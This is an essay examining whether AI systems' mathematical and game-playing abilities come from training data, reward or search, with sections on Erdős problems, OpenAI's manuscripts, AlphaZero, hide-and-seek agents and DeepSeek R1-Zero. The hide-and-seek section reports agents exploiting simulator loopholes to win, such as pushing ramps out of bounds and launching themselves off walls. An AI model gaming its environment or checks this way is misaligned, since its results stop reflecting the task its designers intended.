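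The last column of the table is some evidence that Astra was not just recalling proofs from memory. If it had learned a proof of problem 126 from a forgotten source, it would probably produce the same proof each time, but it found three. That count is Bloom's first impression, and he says it can be hard to tell whether two proofs are really different.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. All the solutions came after June 2026, and no model that Epoch AI had tested by 29 October had a published training cutoff after that month. Models with later cutoffs may have been trained on the solutions, so Epoch AI can compare those models only on problems that were still open at their cutoffs.

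In the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, mathematicians set problems that they had solved in their own research without publishing the proofs, so each problem has a solution of known difficulty. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and the referees passed at least one solution to seven of them.

### New answers from known methods

If a problem has no published answer, a model can't solve it by repeating one. It can still use published methods, as in Astra's proof of problem 548.

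The problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. When k is 4, the limit is n edges. A graph made of separate triangles has exactly n edges and no path through four points, but any graph with more than n edges contains such a path.

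Astra's proof counts one thing in two ways. Take a graph with m edges and put its points in some order. Then pick a later point in the order that shares an edge with the first. The number of ways to do both is exactly 2m(n − 1)!, since there are 2m ways to choose two joined points in order, n − 1 places to put the second one, and (n − 2)! orders for the rest. An inductive argument shows that the same number is at most

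C + (k − 2)n!,

where C counts only cases in which the graph contains the tree. If the graph doesn't contain it, C is zero, so 2m(n − 1)! can't exceed (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! shows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2, as Erdős and Sós had conjectured.

Counting in two ways and induction are standard techniques, and Astra's training text almost certainly contained thousands of examples of both. Yet in 64 years nobody had published a proof that combined them in this way. This is a stronger case than the combinations of skills in Skill-Mix, where an objector could say that a short text about duelling was hardly a new ability, because this combination proves something mathematicians had wanted to know for decades.

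Problem 1 is a similar case involving a disproof. At 18, Erdős studied sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two form such sets, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best construction before Astra reached about 22% of 2^n. Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as one likes for large enough sets. Its argument used matrices, and Bloom has since recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he finds more natural.

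Adamczewski and Bloom do not claim that any of this involves significant new ideas. They warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. They report that the mathematician Terence Tao treats contamination as a matter of degree, ranging from reproducing a solution in the training data to recombining known techniques, which can be legitimate research. An earlier AI solution described by Quanta Magazine is closer to recombination, because it drew on an existing branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

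The training-data objection can accommodate all of this, but in its broadest form it would also apply to human mathematicians, who learn their methods from other people's papers. The objection is stronger if objectors predict specifically that models will succeed where the literature has laid the groundwork and fail elsewhere. The physicist Edward Witten has come close to making such a prediction. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point in the literature for the second half of the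 problem, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, from a model it has not released. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the 372 results. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of them and special cases for another 27%. Only 78 are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute search; most of the others are general proofs. The model had about 4,000 problems to work on, so it produced something publishable on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results, which makes it hard to judge how much human guidance went into the others.

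Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Other mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspect that the model posed them itself. If it did, those questions may have been easy, and open only because nobody had asked them before.

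The most striking manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the relevant zeros on a line where one coordinate, the real part, equals 1/2. The manuscript claims a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never been able to exclude zeros from a strip of fixed width. Leech and colleagues cite the number theorist Frank Calegari's view that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. Yet the manuscript presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours.

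### Checking the proofs

These results are evidence of ability only where the proofs are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and concedes that those without Lean proofs may contain errors. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

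About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. Four days after the release, nobody had done so for the collection as a whole. The zeta result is better supported than most because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, and an outsider has rerun the check.

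An earlier result had shown the need for human readers. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

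Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not yet made public. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture in the theory of computation. Three separate checking programs have accepted Anthropic's version, but no full review by mathematicians is documented, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

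Machine checking makes it likely that many of these results are correct, but it doesn't show where the ideas came from, and an unpublished idea can still reach a company. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Outsiders can't rule out that any particular result drew on unpublished ideas unless they can see the company's training data and the material its model had access to while producing the result.

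### Models that companies train to do mathematics

Even a proof that drew on nobody's unpublished notes would not be an untrained ability in Bommasani and colleagues' sense, because companies now deliberately train models on mathematics. When a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google said that it had used reinforcement learning with more theorem-proving data. In the statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google added that it had given the model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on approaching such questions.

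Nobody could have trained Astra on a proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, since none was known. Its success is evidence of how far deliberate training in mathematics carries over to new problems, but little evidence of what a model can learn from predicting text alone. Vintage base models are better suited to that question, though so far they can barely write a line of Python. A base model trained on all of modern mathematics, with no further training on instructions or rewards, would be a fairer test. Nobody seems to have given one the 68 Erdős conjectures. It would probably solve none of them, if only because it would have to write a complete Lean proof without any practice at working through a long problem.

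## Strategies found by self-play without human data

Astra's proofs were new, but the model had trained on a vast literature that used the same techniques. A program that learns a game only by playing against itself trains on no human games, so any good strategy it finds can't have been copied from them.

### Actions, rewards and search

In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and eventually receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, whereas in next-token prediction the text supplies the right token every time. In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent improves as the agent does.

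DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human data. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's loop of search, play and training.

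The program's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for every move, along with a value between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. At first its weights are random, so these outputs are useless. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times. Each time it follows a line of play, always taking the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N),

until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet, which the network then evaluates. Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the number of times it has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant.

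In an invented example, c is 1 and the search has tried moves from the current position 100 times. The network gave move A a probability of 60%, and the search has tried it 80 times, with an average value of 0.1. The network gave move B a probability of 10%, and the search has tried it 20 times, with an average value of 0.3. The formula gives 0.17 for A and 0.35 for B, so the search tries B next, even though the network gave A six times the probability. If B keeps doing well, it might end up with 75% of the 1,600 visits.

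The program mostly plays the moves that its search has visited most. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − (π₁ ln p₁ + π₂ ln p₂ + …) + a small penalty on large weights.

Here z is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if not, v is the network's estimate of z, each p is the network's probability for a move, and each π is that move's share of the search visits. In the example, training would push the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%. The next search starts from this improved network, so it finds better moves, which become the next training targets. The program played 25,000 games in each round, and a new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games.

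The middle term of this loss is closely related to a language model's loss. If π is 1 for one move and 0 for all the others, the term reduces to −ln p for that move, just as a language model's loss is −ln p for the token that came next. So AlphaGo Zero also trains by prediction, but it predicts the result of its own search instead of what a person did.

### Move 37

The original AlphaGo learned from human games as well as from self-play. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, nobody had found rules of thumb good enough for a program to play Go well, so programs had to learn from game records or self-play. DeepMind first trained one network to predict human experts' moves and then improved it with reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winners of games that the program played against itself.

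In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. Google put the chance that a person would have played it at one in 10,000, in a statement reproduced by History of Information. A professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said the move went against all conventional teaching. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) uses the move as its main example of knowledge that only a machine had.

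The one-in-10,000 figure is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Google gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win, so people sometimes play such moves too. The professional player also said that AlphaGo's decisions owed nothing to the tradition and teaching of human play, which is wrong because AlphaGo had started by imitating human moves.

Even so, imitation alone would probably not have produced the move, since the policy trained on human games gave it a very low probability. The essay *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value during self-play. This is plausible, but self-play started from the human-trained policy, so human games affected which positions the program encountered. Move 37 therefore doesn't show what a system can find without human examples.

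### Go and chess without human games

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games, which made it in effect a data ablation. The program played 4.9 million games against itself over 72 hours. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and at the end of training it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind had also improved the design of the network, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the human games.

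A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some human-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained over 40 days and 29 million games, beat it 89–11. Human games were unnecessary for play at this level, and may have held Master back.

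In another test, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves from records of human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. The result illustrates the limit on the argument for GPT-2, because getting better at predicting people isn't the same as getting better at the task.

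AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go through self-play. It found corner sequences that professionals use, then dropped some of them. After ten hours of training, the corner sequence it played most was a weak one. After 47 hours, it most often played an invasion of the corner that is also common in professional games, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often. Ladders, a way of capturing stones that can run across the board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

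DeepMind then generalized the program to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called it AlphaZero. It received the rules of each game and a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, give these results against the strongest programs they tested:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
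| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

The short training times included an enormous amount of practice. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preliminary version of the work, reports using 5,000 specialized chips just to generate the games.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, and nothing in its objective rewarded playing like a person. It still discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings and played each often during training. It put less weight on material than people do, and often sacrificed pieces early for an advantage that came much later. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its network after training.

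These rediscoveries matter for the training-data objection because they show that a system can reach a known solution without learning it from people. Someone who didn't know how AlphaZero was trained would probably have taken its openings as proof that it was trained on human games. Similarly, when a language model produces something people already know, the similarity alone doesn't prove that the model learned it from text, though that is still the likeliest explanation because it was trained on so much text.

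### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero's unusual moves might come only from looking further ahead than a person can. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) investigated whether its network had also learned ideas that people lack. They tried to extract such ideas and teach them to four top grandmasters.

The network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers defined a concept as a list of weights, v, and measured how strongly a position expresses it by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they looked for the simplest v that scored the line AlphaZero chose at least as high, at every step, as the lines it rejected. (For concepts that AlphaZero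 seemed to be avoiding, they reversed the comparison.)

The researchers tried to teach each concept they found to an earlier version of AlphaZero and kept the concept only if that version learned to choose the right moves in new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from human games and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, because the human games could account for them equally well or better. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

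In one of the resulting puzzles, the enemy king looks weak and most players would attack it. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
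| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The first three players seem to have had 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth 16. If so, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but some by only one or two puzzles. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. One grandmaster solved a puzzle on one concept before the lesson, then missed the right move in a new puzzle on the same concept afterwards. But the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

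The study is modest evidence that self-play produced chess ideas that strong players didn't have and could partly learn. The ideas were mostly new uses of familiar ones. According to Schut and colleagues, they often combined known concepts in ways that broke usual principles such as bringing the king to safety early. They resemble Astra's proofs in this respect, except that AlphaZero also had to discover the familiar ideas itself.

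### Hide-and-seek

The rules of a board game leave little room for surprises about what is possible, but even the designers of a simulated physical world may not know everything its rules allow. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had agents play hide-and-seek in such a world. It contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and the agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place.

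The hiders received +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward. Agents that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. The agents received no reward for touching the boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both over hundreds of millions of games.

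| Stage | Strategy | Games played, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push ramps against the forts and climb in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
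| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later still |

Each strategy in effect gave the other team a new problem to solve, a process Baker and colleagues call an autocurriculum. Ramps helped the seekers only after the hiders had built forts, and locking the ramps helped the hiders only after the seekers had learned to climb them. When the researchers instead rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in, the agents moved objects around without apparent purpose.

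The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, but a fifth followed, "box surfing". Agents in the environment move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are on the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and holds on to it can move the box with itself. OpenAI wrote that it hadn't known its environment supported some of these strategies.

Agents found other loopholes too. Packt Hub reports that some hiders pushed ramps out of the play area by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects, and that seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes took a box and kept running. No person could have demonstrated most of these tricks, because they would not work in the real world.

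The term "tool use" may suggest a more general skill than the agents had, since their skill seems to have been closely tied to the game in which they learned it. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of object and trained them a little further on each. On three tasks, they did somewhat better than agents that had never played the game. But they learned to build a shelter around a post slightly more slowly than those agents, although they had built forts in millions of games.

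### Never demonstrated, but rewarded

The training-data objection fails for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents. Their training data came from their own games, so the researchers knew that it contained no human demonstrations, which nobody can say of a language model's training text.

People did supply AlphaGo Zero with other things, which Silver and colleagues list: the rules of Go, a method of scoring, a network whose input has the same grid as the board, and the fact that a position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images. For hide-and-seek, people also wrote the simulator and decided what to reward. The rules of Go don't show anyone how to play well, but they do determine which moves win, so an objector could argue that the strategies were already implicit in what people supplied. In the same sense, though, the axioms of mathematics determine which theorems are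 true, and a proof can still be a discovery.

Training taught these systems their strategies, because a reward for winning reinforces whatever helps an agent win. When a seeker rode a box to a fort and saw a hider inside, it received a reward, and training made the actions that had got it there more likely. In chess, Schut and colleagues distinguish the final goal, which is always the best result, from a plan's intermediate goals, such as trapping a piece or controlling more of the board. The designers chose the final goal, and training rewarded the intermediate ones as means to it, including some that the designers had never thought of.

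Evidence that an ability was never demonstrated doesn't establish that it was never rewarded. Nobody demonstrated box surfing to the agents, but it earned them plenty of reward. Showing that an ability was never rewarded would require showing that it didn't help the agent win, which is much harder than checking where the data came from.

Demonstration and reward are hard to separate in a language model's pretraining because the next token is both the example the model learns from and the target it is scored on. When a web page includes a translation, for example, the model sees the task done and is scored on predicting it. The loss may reward other abilities, such as keeping track of characters' beliefs, only because they improve prediction, just as the hiders' reward favoured forts only because they blocked the seekers' view. So a search that finds no examples of a task in the training text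 doesn't rule out that training rewarded the ability.

Many language models now learn first from human text and then from rewards in post-training, which makes them more like the original AlphaGo than like AlphaZero. An unusual answer, like move 37, could be partly due to either stage. DeepMind could investigate the role of human examples in Go by training a new program without them, but nobody can do quite the same for a language model, because it needs human text to learn the language in which it answers.

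## Reasoning learned from rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a base model trained on human text, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and rewarded it for correct answers without first training it on worked solutions. The model came to write much longer answers, in which it often rechecked its work. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, states that the researchers "do not explicitly teach the model how to reason". Objectors reply that pretraining had already taught the model to check its work, and that the rewards only made it do so more often.

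### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Every training prompt asked the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compared them with one another:

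advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Such training can therefore reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally, which is the main reason to suspect that it selects abilities instead of creating them.

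Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's writing during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and spiked after step 8,000. In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model interrupts its solution to an equation to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then repeats its first steps, and the excerpt that DeepSeek prints ends before the model reaches an answer.

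A change to the training setup may also have caused the late spike. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and it credits this change with a jump in both length and score.

### Checking before any reward

DeepSeek concedes much of the objection. It did not deliberately add synthetic text to the base model's pretraining data, but according to *DeepSeek-R1*, some of the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included enough mathematics and code to expose the base model to a large amount of written reasoning. DeepSeek says this let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

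Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base before it had received any rewards. They gave it 500 competition problems in DeepSeek's prompt format and found a fair number of answers with "Aha", "wait" or "verify the problem". In one, about Pascal's triangle, the model writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then reaches a correct formula. R1-Zero reflected more often, but the answers in which it did so weren't necessarily more accurate.

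They also offer a more mundane explanation for some of the growth in length. They say GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is therefore penalized by 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and by 0.001 if it has 1,000, so the model learns to make its wrong answers long. When they removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

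A base model's use of "wait" could still be too rare to matter. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word across versions of one base model saved during pretraining and the stage after it, to find when the model starts using it. It also cites a report that self-verification emerged from rewards alone in a model with around a trillion parameters, but notes that the report doesn't give the base model's rate of self-verification. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the behavior first appeared during training on rewards or only became more common.

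### Planting the habits

If rewards only amplify existing habits, a model without those habits should gain little. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers gave the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning to two base models with three billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Both started badly, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%.

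Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. The researchers then briefly trained Llama on Countdown solutions, written by a Claude model, that showed these behaviours, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched Qwen. It did equally well when every example solution was wrong, as long as the examples showed the same behaviours. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens had no such effect, so length alone did not explain the improvement.

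The habits can also come from ordinary text. The researchers continued Llama's pretraining on web pages about mathematics, filtered to favour these behaviours, and Llama again improved as Qwen had. This is close to a data ablation in reverse, and it is the best evidence that pretraining text affects what training with rewards can achieve. But the experiment covers only two small models, one game and a short run. R1-Zero trained for about 40 times as many steps, and Llama might have developed the habits by itself with more time.

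### Gains from meaningless rewards

Many of the experiments in this dispute use Qwen2.5 models, which respond unusually to prompts. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B five mathematics tests with different prompts. It averaged 38.2% when the prompt contained only the question, 23.8% with four solved examples, and 0.0% in DeepSeek's format. They suspect its makers pretrained it on questions followed directly by answers. A team that began reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's format could therefore report a large gain even if training only restored what the model could already do when given just the question.

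*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding the same model at random raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score, but both kinds of faulty reward often did little for Llama and other models. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it can't have taught the model any. The researchers think training amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code.

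Leaked test problems also seem to be part of the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word about 55% of the time. It almost never could with problems published after its release. The researchers also generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, and on these only correct rewards brought steady improvement. So the random-reward results are good evidence that a rising score can mislead, but they don't show that correct rewards teach nothing.

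### Many attempts at the same problem

A fairer comparison gives the base model more than one try. Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Levine and colleagues scored talkie's Python programs this way, with k = 100. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In an invented example with two problems, a base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The averages over both problems are:

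| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more problems. In practice nobody knows p, the chance that a single answer is correct, so researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, counting the correct ones and calculating the chance that k of the n, picked at random, include a correct one. If two of ten answers are correct, 56 of the 120 ways to pick three contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

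*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models usually caught up with or overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The table shows the results, in percent, for one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on a set of olympiad-level problems.

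| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently and can make it lose some. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions instead raised its pass@k above the base model's at every k they tried. This supports the objectors, since new demonstrations seem to have added abilities where rewards had not.

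*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in two smaller Qwen models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems for which a model's single most likely answer was correct only after training. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts.

Yue and colleagues' results are less one-sided than their conclusion. They tried six training algorithms. At 256 attempts, models trained with three of them matched or slightly beat the base model on the olympiad problems, and models trained with any of the six did so on MATH-500. The decline in the table came with longer training under one algorithm.

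Guessing is a bigger problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's answers vary more than a trained model's, so it is more likely to hit the answer by chance. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning on five of six problems, and the trained model on four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests.

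*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if the model solves it in at least a certain share of its attempts. At a threshold of 50%, the base model in the invented example would score zero and the trained model 50%. This removes lucky guesses, but it measures reliability, which everyone agrees training improves.

### Problems the base model fails

The other side looks for problems that a trained model solves and its starting model can't. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, including on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. But the starting model had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning,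 so the study is better evidence of what rewards can add after such training than of what they can do without it.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile this with the falling pass@256. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that R1-Zero received.) The researchers tracked individual problems and found that some that had gone unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others dropped out. A flat or falling total can hide both movements. When they updated the model only on questions where all eight of its attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's. (GRPO's formula gives no signal in that case, so they presumably scored failures differently.)

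Chance may explain some of the newly solved problems. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256, without any further training. The result for the total is harder to attribute to chance.

The losses have a plausible explanation too. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that they should occur on problems the base model rarely solves. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one less than 2% of the time. Training may therefore commit the model to a wrong approach before it finds the right one.

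*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that rewards could also create an ability by improving its parts. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model will complete the whole solution about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, though it almost never completed the whole solution. This is much like Arora and Goyal's argument about combined skills, but with rewards in place of text.

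*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found that showing a small Qwen model a variety of strategies beforehand allowed rewards to select among them, and that giving it harder problems during reinforcement learning led it to improve a strategy. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly reports a consensus that rewards sharpen what a base model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

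*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and concludes that training seems to have built these behaviours from scratch. But the features might have existed all along and only later come into use during reasoning, so the finding doesn't rule out selection.

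### What would separate creating from selecting

The claim that a base model could already solve a problem is informative only if the two sides agree on a limit to the number of attempts, such as 1,000 or 10,000. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's untrained network would eventually have played any of its later strategies by accident, but nobody concludes that the strategies were already in the random network.

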